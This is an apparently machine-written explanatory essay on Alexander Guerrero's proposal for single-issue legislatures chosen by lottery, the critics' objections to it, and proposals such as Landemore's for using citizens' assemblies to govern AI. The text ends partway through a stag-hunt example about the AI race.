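# Alexander Guerrero's lottocracy as a model for governing AI

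## What is lottocracy, and why does Guerrero want to replace elections?

Lottocracy is a proposed system of government that chooses lawmakers by lottery instead of election. Alexander Guerrero, a philosopher at Rutgers University, introduced the idea in a 2014 paper, "Against Elections", and developed it in a book, *Lottocracy: Democracy Without Elections* (2024). He would replace elected legislatures with single-issue, lottery-selected legislatures, or SILLs, each making law in one policy area, such as health care or immigration. Other writers have proposed that citizens chosen by lottery help govern artificial intelligence, and Guerrero has worked out in unusual detail what giving such citizens real power would involve.

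Sortition is the practice of choosing people by lot for public office or a public task, and it is far older than modern elections. Ancient Athens used lotteries to fill three of its four major governmental institutions, as Guerrero notes in an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Single Issue Lottocratic System*. Today sortition is mostly used for citizens' assemblies. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes them, describes a citizens' assembly as a group picked by lottery to be broadly representative of a community, whose members learn about a question, deliberate and write recommendations for those in power. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia convened an assembly of 160 people to review its voting system. The assembly proposed a new system, which about 58% of voters backed in a 2005 referendum, short of the 60% the government required.

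Few assemblies get even that close to making law. Most hand a report to elected officials, who may ignore it. In UVA Law's *Free Range Podcast Alex Guerrero* (2023), Guerrero gives climate assemblies as an example of officials doing so. He values the assemblies as experiments, but he thinks elections undermine any institution that works alongside them. In his own summary of his book, posted on the sortition blog Equality by Lot as *Alexander Guerrero's new book* (2024), he argues that many of the problems will remain if elections keep a significant role anywhere in the system. That rules out the popular compromise of one elected chamber and one chamber drawn by lot.

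### From ignorance to capture

An election creates what economists call a principal–agent relationship. Voters (the principals) give a task to a representative (the agent), and the threat of being voted out is supposed to keep her working for them. In "Against Elections" Guerrero argued that this threat does not work, and he restated the argument step by step in a 2021 paper. The argument begins with the volume and technical complexity of modern policy. To judge her representative's record, a voter would need to know several things that she almost certainly does not.

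*The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures* describes four kinds of voter ignorance, any one of which can break the link between what representatives do and whether they keep their seats. After a legislature votes on drug prices, for example, a voter may not know how her representative voted (conduct ignorance) or how drug pricing works (issue ignorance). Even if she knows both, she may not know whether the vote was good for the country (broad evaluative ignorance) or for her (narrow evaluative ignorance). Guerrero thinks voters are ignorant because it is rational, not because they are stupid. One person's vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who spends her evenings reading about drug pricing gets very little for it.

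Guerrero argues that free and competitive elections are not enough for meaningful accountability, which also requires voters who can monitor and evaluate their representatives. Without it, representatives are easily captured by those who do watch them closely, namely industries with a financial stake in the outcome. He defines capture as an official using her position to advance the interests of the powerful where those interests conflict with responsive or good policy. Capture does not require bribery, because powerful interests can ensure that only congenial candidates are viable in the first place, a point he makes in the passages of the *Aeon* essay quoted in Equality by Lot's *Alexander Guerrero*. A captured official may also sincerely believe that the policy her backers want is the best one, because she hears from some experts and not others and never commissions the study that would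 embarrass those backers.

Guerrero names two resulting failures, of responsiveness and of good governance, in the abstract of his 2014 paper, which The Living Library reproduces. Policy is responsive when it tracks what people believe, prefer or value, so that different preferences would have produced different policy. Good governance requires policy that deals sensibly with the problems at hand. It would not help for representatives to shut out lobbyists and simply copy their voters' opinions, because those opinions are uninformed. Guerrero describes this with the programmers' phrase "garbage in, garbage out".

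Guerrero's argument depends most on the empirical claim that voters' ignorance leads to capture. He cites the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that US policy mostly follows the preferences of the richest Americans when they conflict with those of the working and middle classes. This is good evidence of unresponsiveness, but weaker evidence that voters' ignorance causes it. In the discussion under Equality by Lot's *Alex Guerrero* (2014), a reader of Guerrero's 2014 paper argued instead that only people who are already prominent can win elections in a large country, so even perfectly informed voters would be choosing among members of an elite with its own interests.

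By 2023, Guerrero was listing four faults of elections: failed accountability; partisan hostility, which he traces partly to voting rules that produce two dominant parties; a bias towards whatever brings benefits before the next election; and the unrepresentative make-up of the people who win. On the last point, Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, a 2025 review of his book, reports that the median member of Congress has more than twelve times the net worth of the median US household.

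Guerrero says in the UVA Law interview that he came to lotteries after working at law school with faculty who studied campaign finance reform. A cap on donations would take away one tool of the powerful, but voters would know no more than before about what their representatives did. Representatives would therefore still face few consequences for serving someone other than voters, and the powerful would keep their other tools, such as influence over the news and well-paid jobs for politicians who leave office.

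Guerrero raises similar objections to the other standard remedies. Civic education runs into the same lack of incentive. Party labels and endorsements save effort, but they are often too crude for a particular issue, and working out which endorsers to trust can take as long as studying the issue itself. Small local governments face problems that are easier to understand, but climate change and pandemics are too large for them. Giving extra votes to the knowledgeable, a form of epistocracy (rule by those who know most), violates political equality and might not prevent capture. Guerrero does not present these replies as decisive, and a reader who thinks that two or three of the remedies together would restore tolerable accountability has little reason to accept the rest of his argument.

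### The design

Guerrero has changed the numbers in his proposal over the years but kept its basic structure. Every adult citizen is eligible, members serve for three years, and a third of each body is replaced every year. The figures below are for the US federal government, where single-issue, lottery-selected legislatures (SILLs) would take over the work of Congress.

| | 2014 essay | 2021 paper | 2024 book |
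|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | 20 or 25 | 30 | 20 |
| Members of each | 300 | 300 | 450 |
| Legislators in all | 6,000–7,500 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| New members a year | 2,000–2,500 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Yearly pay | "significant" | about $500,000 | $100,000, or 1.1 times usual income for those who earn more |

A hypothetical bill to tighten the limit on lead in drinking water can illustrate how a SILL would work. The bill would go through the Water Quality and Water Access SILL, an example from Boston Review.

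The first step is setting the agenda. Advocacy groups and citizens' groups submit proposals, including the lead bill, and the 300 members in their second or third year choose which to take up. The 150 first-year members take no part in that choice. Five final proposals each get a day-long discussion, and a poll of citizens who followed all five discussions guides the members.

In the learning phase, the members hear from experts, advocates, stakeholders and ordinary community members. For the lead bill, that might mean toxicologists, water companies and people who live in towns with old pipes. Who gets to speak matters a great deal, because lobbies that cannot choose the legislators will try to influence which speakers they hear. Experts might be chosen at random from a database, while advocates and stakeholders would qualify by collecting signatures and group endorsements. Under the 2021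 scheme, experts must also explain the basis of their expertise and disclose who funds them. A separate body of former SILL members, the Learning Phase Structural Assembly, oversees the selection.

Members then consult the public, online or at town-hall meetings in their home areas, where they explain what they have learned and collect information and advice. When a reader objected in 2014 that angry crowds would bully the members, Guerrero admitted on Equality by Lot that he was torn about this phase. He kept it partly because people are more likely to accept a law if the legislators have talked to them about it. He wanted members to use the meetings to hear different perspectives, not to count how many people were on each side.

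Members deliberate in the full body and in smaller groups, with rules to even out who speaks and some people assigned to argue against the emerging view. Committees may write competing drafts, aides check the legal form, and the SILL publishes the drafts for comment before it votes. If the bill passes, the lead limit becomes law, whereas a citizens' assembly could only have recommended it. In some versions, the executive branch or another SILL must also agree.

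Service is voluntary. Guerrero thinks a state can compel people to turn up but cannot easily compel them to take part in good faith, so he relies on pay, relocation expenses and legal protection for members' careers. To receive the 2021 salary of $500,000, members would have to avoid prohibited contact with interested parties during service, take no money from them before or after it, and accept continued monitoring. Salaries for 9,000 legislators would cost $4.5 billion a year at that rate, or $900 million at the book's minimum of $100,000 each. The lower salary is easier to defend to taxpayers but gives a shopkeeper less reason to close for three years, and critics have emphasized the question of who would decline.

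Twenty single-issue, lottery-selected legislatures (SILLs) are bound to make decisions that conflict. A lead limit, for example, costs money that has to be budgeted. In 2021 Guerrero sketched "meta-assemblies" to handle budgets, taxation, ethics and procedure, whose members might be SILL veterans. The book gives this sort of work to structural assemblies. In *Lottocracy*, her review of the book, the philosopher Amanda Greene (2026) says these assemblies would keep policy coherent and help the SILLs coordinate. She also mentions executive assemblies, which would carry policy out.

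### What the lottery adds, and what the single issue adds

Lottery selection and single-issue scope could each be adopted without the other. In the 2021 paper, Guerrero describes elected single-issue legislatures in which each citizen would vote for only three of the thirty bodies, so that she had less to keep track of. She could choose the three herself or be assigned them by test or by lot. He prefers to combine lottery selection with single-issue scope for practical reasons. Thirty elected bodies would multiply what voters as a whole need to monitor, and a general legislature drawn by lot would require amateurs to master every subject at once.

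The lottery guards against capture when legislators are selected. Nobody runs for office, so donors can't decide which candidates are viable. Nobody needs money for the next campaign either, so improper payments should be easier to spot. Rotation makes lasting influence harder to buy, since a bought legislator leaves within three years, while a friendly committee chair might stay for decades. Members also have no electoral reason to favour quick, visible results.

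In a lottocracy, legislators represent citizens as a statistical sample of them. Guerrero takes this idea, called indicative representation, from the philosopher Philip Pettit. An elected representative is meant to track what her constituents think. Legislators drawn by lot take no instructions from constituents, and their votes serve as an estimate of what the country would think if it had time to study the matter. If people who resemble a given citizen come to favour the lead limit after months of evidence and argument, that is some reason to believe that she would have come to favour it too.

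Members have that time because each SILL covers a single issue. A member of the water SILL can study water for three years, while a member of Congress must vote on airline rules, farm subsidies and national defence. The other advantages in the 2021 paper mostly concern attention. In a general legislature, one or two heated issues can absorb public debate for a year or more, and special interests can get their way on the rest in what Guerrero calls the shadows. A standing body for each subject keeps all of them in view. Lobbyists would know exactly which body to target, but Guerrero replies that they already know where to go in Congress, since most bills are sent to specialised committees that hardly any voter follows, and most die there. Separate bodies also stop a quarrel over immigration from blocking agreement on water, and let people who disagree about immigration work together on water.

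Single-issue legislatures also lose the chance to trade votes across subjects, a common way to reach compromise in general legislatures. It is hard to say how the gains and losses would balance because, as Guerrero concedes, single-issue legislatures of any kind have hardly been tried.

### The odds of being represented, and of serving

If nobody declined to serve, a SILL would resemble the country as closely as any random sample of 450 people. A group that makes up 10% of the population would hold 45 of the 450 seats on average, with a standard deviation of √(450 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 6, so about 95% of the time it would hold between 32 and 58. Representation is less predictable for smaller groups. A group of 1% would average four or five seats and have about a 1% chance of getting none, so at any given time there is roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one of the twenty SILLs has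 no member from it. In the older design with 300 members, the chance of a given SILL having none was nearer 5%. Refusals change all of these figures, because the people who accept an invitation are not a random sample of those who receive one.

A person's chance of serving depends heavily on which institutions are counted. Federal SILLs take in 3,000 people a year, or 180,000 over sixty years of adult life. With roughly 265 million adults in the United States, each person's chance is about 0.07%, or one in 1,500. Greene reports that the book puts the lifetime chance of serving in any lottocratic institution at roughly 12%. Guerrero uses this figure to argue that a lottery offers more meaningful participation than a vote with almost no chance of deciding anything.

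Federal SILLs alone cannot account for the 12% lifetime chance of serving, which would take more than half a million new members a year. Greene does not list the bodies included in that figure, but Guerrero wrote in 2021 that the odds would become "quite considerable" if SILLs were ubiquitous at the federal, state and municipal levels, so it very probably counts all three. Even if every state had a network as large as the federal one, the lifetime chance would be only about 3.5%, and cities and counties would have to supply the rest. The opportunity to make law that Guerrero weighs against the vote would therefore be mostly local.

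### How Guerrero judges a political system

Guerrero treats political institutions as tools for solving the morally important practical problems that people face when they live close together. On this view, which he calls political functionalism, institutions are good to the extent that they help a society solve those problems. The aims include wellbeing, individual autonomy, social equality and justice, and the protection of certain moral rights. He adds a contextualist condition that nobody can say whether an institution will work in a society without knowing things about that society, such as how educated and how diverse it is.

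To compare systems under that condition, Guerrero looks for a capacity that any of them would need. He calls it sensibility and told readers of Equality by Lot that it has two parts: the ability to appreciate the world as it is, and the ability to respond to it in light of that. A captured legislature can fail at both, since it ignores some problems and does not want to solve others. The standard assumes that there are objective moral facts for policy to get right or wrong, but not that people will ever agree on them. Here Guerrero disagrees with those deliberative democrats who hope that good discussion will end in consensus.

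Guerrero judges political systems by how democratic they are as well as by their results. He holds that a system is more democratic the better it does on equal respect, participation, individual rights and responsiveness, and he argues that lottocracy does at least as well as elections on all four. Still, how the two compare depends on the conditions. He told the UVA Law interviewer that elections work well where people know the issues and one another and can see what their officials do, but that they do worse as societies grow. By the same reasoning, lottocracy might suit one society and fail in another. He said Congress would be "an absurd place to start". He would begin with cities and counties, see what goes wrong, and ask whether the results would hold at a larger scale.

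## Does the case for lottocracy survive its critics?

Guerrero claims only that legislatures drawn by lot would do better than elected ones, not that they would be free of faults. Several of his critics agree that elections work badly, but they doubt that a lottery would fix the problems he describes, and they think citizens would lose more from abolishing elections than he admits.

### Capture and competence

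A lottery stops donors from choosing legislators, but donors can still reward legislators after they leave office. The political theorists Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, suspect that this problem would be worse in a lottocracy. Suppose a trade group is known for giving well-paid jobs to former legislators who helped it. An elected legislator who wants such a job usually also wants to keep her seat, which limits how far she will go against her voters. A member of a SILL loses her seat after three years whatever she does, so she doesn't have that reason to hold back.

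Guerrero relies on his rules about outside money and contact with interested parties to prevent such deals. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley who reviewed Guerrero's book for Boston Review, objects that a state could impose similar rules on elected politicians, in which case the rules are no argument for lottocracy. His objection holds for rules about jobs after office, but less clearly for rules about contact during it, since politicians who need campaign money have to meet potential donors. The size of a SILL also helps Guerrero's case. To buy a majority of the water SILL, a company would need 226 of its 450 members, and 150 members leave every year. At a million dollars each, 226 members would cost $226 million. An industry facing an expensive law might be willing to pay that, but it would struggle to keep so many payments secret.

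Stricter safeguards would create new problems. Landa and Pevnick expect that heavy penalties for misconduct would deter cautious people from serving, leaving a body of risk-takers and fame-seekers that no longer resembles the country. Compulsory service would solve that problem, but they think it restricts freedom too much and compare it to *The Hunger Games*. Changing the length of terms only replaces one kind of capture with another. Members who serve briefly depend on civil servants for information, and civil servants who dislike a policy can delay it until its supporters leave. Longer terms let members stand up to the civil service but also give them more time to get to know lobbyists.

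Special interests could also influence what the members hear, rather than the members directly. Umbers (2018), in *Against Lottocracy*, doubts that lotteries would bring the benefits their supporters expect. One of his reasons, as Slater (2025) recounts in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, is that wealthy people could fund favourable research by the experts whom a SILL is likely to call. Kolodny adds that special interests could capture the agenda, because most people would hardly know that a water SILL existed, and those with the time and money to write proposals for it would probably be special interests. Water companies threatened with a stricter lead limit could submit many proposals about other things. They could also pack the poll that guides the members, since few ordinary citizens can take a week off work to follow five days of discussion.

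A supporter of sortition, writing in Equality by Lot's *A predictable critique of Guerrero's Lottocracy* (2025), concedes that this criticism is effective and attributes this to Guerrero's assumption that the public cannot represent its own interests without guidance. A lottocrat with more faith in ordinary people could drop the poll and let members set their own agenda, but the members would still depend on whoever organised their work. In *The Oasis and the Mirage*, the political theorist Pénigaud de Mourgues reports on two French citizens' conventions that he observed, on climate and on the end of life. He found the participants very compliant towards the organisers, and he calls the facilitators the true "masterminds" of the deliberations, working with few checks. He also concluded from the discussions that such assemblies threaten the interests of the super-rich, so dependence on facilitators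 need not mean control by the wealthy. But these conventions only made recommendations, and people would try much harder to control a body that made law.

Competence is a separate worry. Kolodny accepts that anyone could learn to judge policy with enough time and training, but he doubts that three years is enough. He cites a figure that 54% of Americans read at a sixth-grade level (that of a child of eleven or twelve) and guesses that two years of training might bring them to an eighth-grade level. They would then have to evaluate expert testimony on a very complex subject, and soon afterwards they would leave and take their knowledge with them. He overstates this loss of knowledge, because Guerrero staggers the terms so that 300 of the 450 members would always have at least a year's experience. Reading level is also only a rough guide to how well someone can follow a witness and ask questions.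 The hardest cases are those in which experts disagree, because a member may understand two toxicologists and still be unable to tell which is right. Guerrero's rule that experts must disclose their funding would help members spot a biased witness, but not an honest one who is mistaken.

Kolodny also doubts that the members would resemble the country. Someone living off a trust fund can easily accept a three-year post, while someone caring for a grandparent or running a small shop may have to refuse. Guerrero himself makes this point against Hélène Landemore, another advocate of sortition, writing that "self-selection in politics results in dramatic skew along every demographic dimension". The salary and relocation payments he proposes would reduce the skew, but they would not help a carer whose grandparent cannot relocate. Quotas could correct for age or income, but not for differences that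 nobody measures, such as confidence or interest in politics.

Landa and Pevnick also make a positive case for elections. An elected legislator's vote matters a great deal, which gives her a reason to study the issues, and she must face the voters, which gives her a reason to use what she learns on their behalf. Members of a SILL would have the first reason but not the second. This worries Landa and Pevnick, who cite evidence from Feddersen and colleagues (2009) that people whose decisions carry more weight act more selfishly when nobody can hold them to account.

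Guerrero would answer that voters are too ignorant to hold anyone to account. Landa and Pevnick reply that voters need only judge results, such as the state of the economy, which is much easier than judging policies. This seems right for results that people notice before the next election. It is less convincing for lead in drinking water, which can harm people for years before anyone connects it with a vote in Congress. If elections restrain legislators only on the most visible issues, replacing them with a lottocracy gives up little on the rest. According to Greene, Landa and Pevnick's 2025 article, "Should We Be Lottocrats?", disputes Guerrero's view that the failures of elections are endemic.

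No lottocracy exists, so nobody can settle this by comparing its record with that of electoral systems. Landa and Pevnick acknowledge this, and they limit their claim to well-designed electoral systems, admitting that existing ones are not well designed. Guerrero has a good argument that a lottery would close one important route to capture, but neither he nor his critics have shown whether there would be less capture overall or more.

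The political scientist Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, would keep selection by lottery but give the people selected a different task. He thinks law-making is too open-ended for people who need training, because whoever trains them gains power over them. In his view, limiting each body to one issue does not solve this problem, since many of the most important decisions are about how to divide limited resources between issues. He expects that facilitators would end up making those decisions behind the scenes. Guerrero would give those decisions to structural assemblies instead. But the members of an assembly that weighs water against schools and defence need to understand all three, which is the burden that single-issue bodies were supposed to remove.

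Bagg proposes citizen oversight juries. If a government agency approved a merger, for example, and opponents alleged that it had favoured the companies over the public, a randomly selected jury would hear both sides. It would then decide whether the opponents had met a standard of proof set in advance. Service would be compulsory, which would leave little room for self-selection, and would last days or weeks, which would give anyone little time to cultivate the jurors. Depending on the law that set it up, the jury could overturn the approval or send it for further review.

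Oversight juries keep the advantage that Guerrero's critics find hardest to deny, that nobody can influence who is chosen. But they would do little about the problems that captured legislatures neglect, which Guerrero complains about as much as bad decisions. A jury can strike down a favour to a water company, but it cannot make a legislature replace lead pipes it would rather ignore.

### The people who are not drawn

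Kolodny points out that about 99.997% of citizens in a lottocracy would have no direct influence over policy at any given time. Under elections they have some, because they choose between parties that will do different things. He takes this point from Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati, whose book *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024) argues at length against government by lot. As Pénigaud de Mourgues explains their view, citizens are political equals when they exercise power together, as in an election, whereas a lottery gives them only an equal chance of exercising power over everyone else.

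Guerrero replies that elections do not give people equal influence either. Representatives have far more power over policy than other citizens under both systems. The media also gives rich people extra influence over who is elected, while nobody can influence who is chosen by a fair lottery. But the lottery makes this influence equal by reducing everyone's to zero, which will not satisfy people who wanted some.

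How much they would lose depends on what votes achieve. Kolodny quotes a passage in which Guerrero describes a legislature that supports a war, oil subsidies and corporate tax breaks at one moment and opposes nearly all of them the next. Kolodny takes this as proof that elections have consequences, and it is evidence that votes make a difference. But it does not show that voters get what they want. They may influence policy without controlling it, like a driver who steers with her eyes shut. Guerrero's argument from ignorance is about control, so this objection does not refute it.

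Guerrero also says that people outside the SILLs could still protest, petition, organise and donate to causes, and would have some chance of serving. Kolodny asks why the members should listen to them. On Guerrero's account, the public's opinions about policy reflect ignorance or capture, so members should listen only to what people can tell them about their own lives. This goes too far, because an informed legislator can recognise a good argument from an uninformed person. Even so, protesters could influence a SILL only by persuading its members. Elections also let people win by outnumbering their opponents, whereas Guerrero does not want members to decide by how many people hold a view.

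Greene is suspicious of how easily lottocracy passes Guerrero's tests. Guerrero lists ten things political equality could mean and rejects some as unattractive or infeasible, and lottocracy does well enough on the rest. He treats accountability similarly. Any decision-maker might owe moral accountability to the people she affects, and Guerrero thinks members of a SILL could have as much of it as elected politicians. He sees little value in political accountability once it is separated from the moral kind. Greene answers that people value the two together, because political accountability often encourages moral accountability.

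The French conventions give her some support. Pénigaud de Mourgues reports that when researchers asked members of the climate convention whom they represented, the vast majority said themselves or people like them. By the end, members distrusted the general public even more than they distrusted the government. A SILL could teach its members to feel responsible to everyone, but they might not feel that way when they join.

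Greene's main objection is that lottocracy has no obvious outlet for mass movements of reform. She follows John Stuart Mill, who thought that a parliament needs a point around which opponents of the prevailing view can gather. Elections provide one, since an opposition party can collect discontent about many issues and try to take power. Guerrero replies that reasonable disagreements would be handled better in a SILL than in an election, and that losers would accept their losses if they thought the system fair. He sees little hope under any institutions for groups that are simply hostile to each other. Greene objects that real conflicts rarely fit only one of these categories. A strike, for example, can be both a fight between two groups and a reasonable disagreement about pay.

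Guerrero could give a better answer, which is that a lottery responds to changes in public opinion. If a movement raised support for a policy from 40% to 60% of the population, it could expect about the same rise among newly drawn members, without needing a leader. Three years later, everyone in the SILL would have come from the changed population. But companies could also try to change public opinion, and Landa and Pevnick expect energy firms in a lottocracy to spend heavily on changing what the public thinks about climate change. Guerrero argued in 2014 that advertising can sell a likeable candidate but cannot give people detailed guidance on legislation. Landa and Pevnick reply that advertisers could promote a broad ideology and let the members work out the details.

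Even a successful movement could not change the government's whole direction at once. It would have to win over the climate, energy and trade SILLs separately, and it could not remove a SILL that ignored it. Kolodny thinks people who cared about many issues would soon want an organisation to follow all twenty SILLs for them, in other words a political party. Such a party could write proposals and supply witnesses, but it could never win office.

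Some critics think that losing party competition would endanger democracy itself. Bagg notes that parties have the means and the motive to resist attacks on democracy. According to Equality by Lot's *Umbers* (2019), Umbers argues that elections give people regular occasions to speak and organise, so governments might find it easier to restrict those freedoms if elections were gone. The post dismisses the benefits Umbers sees in elections as essentially symbolic, since they do not turn popular values and interests into policy. That dismissal is too quick, because the freedom to organise against the government is useful even to people who never get the policies they want. Guerrero has done less to answer this objection than any other part of the case against lottocracy.

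### Does the argument prove too much?

Guerrero's SILLs would rely on experts to teach their members. If political institutions exist to solve problems, it is fair to ask, as Kolodny does, why those experts should not make the decisions themselves, since nobody would ask a random group of people to listen to engineers and then design a bridge.

Guerrero objects to epistocracy partly because it violates political equality. Kolodny tests this objection with a variation on lottocracy in which a lottery chooses eighteen-year-olds to serve as legislators for life. Everyone would have had an equal chance, and the legislators would have decades to become experts. Yet most people would know from eighteen that they would never govern, and the system would not seem much more democratic than rule by experts. Guerrero could object that life members would lose touch with ordinary life, or that lobbyists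 would influence them. But he relies on testimony to inform members about other people's lives and on safeguards to keep lobbyists away, and Kolodny asks why these would not be enough here too.

The example shows that people want more from political equality than an equal chance of being chosen. It is less damaging to Guerrero's worry about capture, since safeguards that work for three years might not work for forty. The comparison with a bridge also leaves out much of politics. Engineers know how to build a bridge, but they aren't trained to judge whether the town needs a bridge more than a clinic, or who should pay for it. Guerrero can consistently want experts to advise on how to reach a goal and ordinary people to decide which goals matter.

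Slater, a philosopher at Glasgow, replaces the experts with a machine. He imagines an AI called Landru, after a computer that rules a society in *Star Trek*. Landru learns what people want from surveys and social media and proposes policies that nearly everyone considers far better than those of politicians. The politicians start copying its proposals. One day a politician departs from them, with bad results, and the public votes in a referendum to let Landru decide everything. Slater assumes that it would be ethical and would have no wish to dominate anyone. It could take account of every citizen and respond as soon as opinions changed, and it would cost less than a legislature. His argument runs as follows:

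1. Responsiveness and good governance should determine how a society makes its laws.
2. An AI like Landru would do better on both than elected legislators or legislators drawn by lot.
3. So a society that had such an AI ought to let it make the laws.

Slater accepts the second premise for the sake of argument and rejects the first. He admits in a footnote that Guerrero does not hold the first premise either. Guerrero argues that lottocracy would do better than elections on both counts, which does not commit him to saying that nothing else matters. The Landru argument therefore does not refute him, but it does show that good results alone could never justify choosing lottocracy over every alternative. To explain why people should prefer a SILL to Landru, Guerrero needs values such as participation and equal respect, which Lafont, Urbinati and Greene think lottocracy serves badly.

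Slater thinks the missing element is authorization. He compares the public to an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without asking. She might have chosen the same furniture, but she can still feel wronged because the decision was hers to make. If she had told the assistant to decide such things, he would not have wronged her, even though she still would not have made the decision herself. Slater thinks a people, like a person, is autonomous only if it is responsible for the shape of its own life, and a law that matches what the public would have wanted is not enough to make it responsible.

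Slater sets two conditions. The public must authorize decisions regularly rather than once and for all, and it must know something about what it is authorizing and why. Laws written by a SILL could meet both conditions if the members explained their reasons and the public then voted on the result. His example is Ireland, where a citizens' assembly determined the question for a referendum on abortion. Laws written by an AI would also need a public vote, and the AI would have to be able to explain why it chose one policy over another. Not everyone would have to understand the explanation, as long as some people could understand it and explain it to the rest.

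Slater counts voting for representatives as a form of authorization, but elections may not meet his conditions. Elections are regular, but voters may not know enough, given that Guerrero's argument starts from their ignorance. A single vote also has to cover many laws. Zakaras, in *Lot and Democratic Representation*, quotes three political scientists who say that voters cannot "control a thousand targets with one instrument". According to a 2020 book review in La Vie des idées, one of the three, Adam Przeworski, regards self-government through elections as largely a myth, because those who govern still impose rules on everyone else.

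A strict reading of Slater's conditions would therefore condemn most laws that elected legislatures pass. A looser reading might allow lottocracy. Slater considers a society that votes every fifty years on whether to keep Landru, or to keep a lottocracy, and grants that such votes might be enough if they were frequent, though he does not say how frequent. If a general election authorizes laws that hardly any voter has heard of, a vote every four years on whether to keep the SILLs seems to authorize the laws they make as well. However, an election lets voters choose between programmes, which gives them some say over the general direction of policy but very little over particular laws. A vote on the SILLs would only let them choose whether to keep the system or end it.

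Public votes on particular laws would do better, and some supporters of sortition already want them. Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) suggests letting the public veto measures by referendum, or requiring public endorsement. Lafont and Urbinati, who oppose lottocracy, favour letting citizens propose and ratify measures, with a randomly selected body choosing and amending those that go on the ballot. But referendums would return decisions to the voters whose ignorance Guerrero wanted to get around. If each of his twenty SILLs passed only one law a year, the public would face twenty referendums on subjects that most people had not studied.

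It would be more practical to hold votes only on the most important laws, or when enough citizens demanded one. Voters could then treat the SILL's decision as evidence. If 400 of 450 ordinary people supported a lead limit after months of study, a voter with no time to read about lead would have some reason to support it too. Landa and Pevnick recommend giving randomly selected bodies limited influence of this sort. They warn that if the public always followed the SILL, the SILL would in effect be making the law again, and lobbyists would have as much reason as ever to capture it.

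## Could bodies chosen by lot govern AI?

Guerrero does not appear to have proposed a legislature for AI. His standard examples of subjects for a SILL are older issues, such as water and immigration, and his recent interviews make the case for lottocracy in general. Jacobin presented its December 2025 interview with him, *A Lottocratic Political System Would Empower Ordinary People*, as an argument for breaking the power of economic elites. The podcast *The Shape of the World*, which interviewed him in October 2026, describes him as convinced that lotteries would reduce corruption and the influence of money. Perhaps the closest subject he has discussed at length is environmental policy, in his interview with UVA Law, since it is also technical and crosses borders.

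Others have applied sortition to AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* treats sortition and deliberation as the dominant approach in research on AI and democracy, and finds it too narrow. The most prominent advocate of using sortition for AI is Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale. None of her AI proposals would require a country to abolish elections.

### A bill of rights, then a constitution

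In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus both told Congress that the United States needed an agency to regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Neither mentioned the public, and Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) replied in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* with a plan for randomly selected citizens to help govern AI worldwide. Audrey Tang was then Taiwan's digital minister, and Andrew Sorota was a researcher on democracy and technology. Under their plan, a global assembly would agree on limits for AI and write a universal bill of rights to guide its development. Local assemblies would then write policies to suit their own legal systems.

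They wanted the United Nations to commission the process and separate groups, including leaders in AI, to design and run it. An AI executive who helped to design a global assembly could affect its questions and witnesses without choosing any of its members. Organisers strongly influenced the French conventions that Pénigaud de Mourgues observed. The plan offers some protection, because former members of citizens' assemblies would also sit on the governing body.

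Three years later, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), Landemore thought there might not be time to start with assemblies and proposed starting with the chatbots people already use. ChatGPT, Gemini and others would ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do for them and what it should never do, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution for AI within months. People would then debate the draft online. Local and national citizens' assemblies would then send their conclusions to a global assembly, which the UN would convene and which could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

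Only the assemblies in the last stage would use a lottery. Chatbot users select themselves, and Guerrero has previously criticised Landemore for relying on self-selection. She admits that the users may be unrepresentative and that the models would add biases. She cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. She responds that early democratic constitutions also excluded people, most obviously women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion without starting again.

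The defence depends on how likely the correction is to happen. Landemore looks to governments and the UN for the money and official standing the assemblies need, but she also says no government now has the will to act alone. If the assemblies never met, the world would be left with a text that AI companies had collected and their models had written.

No court could enforce the constitution. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate, though doing so damages their reputation somewhat. She adds that countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on computer chips. This threat would be weakest against the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips.

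A seat inside a company would give citizens chosen by lot more direct power. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested replacing or supplementing OpenAI's appointed board members with a citizens' assembly drawn from all over the world. Such an assembly might be able to slow OpenAI down, but OpenAI's competitors could carry on.

### The race as a stag hunt

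Many people in the industry see the same difficulty. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace, and Altman agreed within hours. Both promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access to their systems.

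In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) explain that the race continues anyway because American companies are racing one another and the United States is racing China. The companies can also use the race with China to excuse their own, by saying that regulation at home would let China win.

Landemore and Tang think a race like this is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. The stag hunt is named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag would escape. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter goes after it only if he expects someone else to leave. For AI, the stag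 is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on trust. The table gives the value to one company of each outcome.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 3 | 2 |

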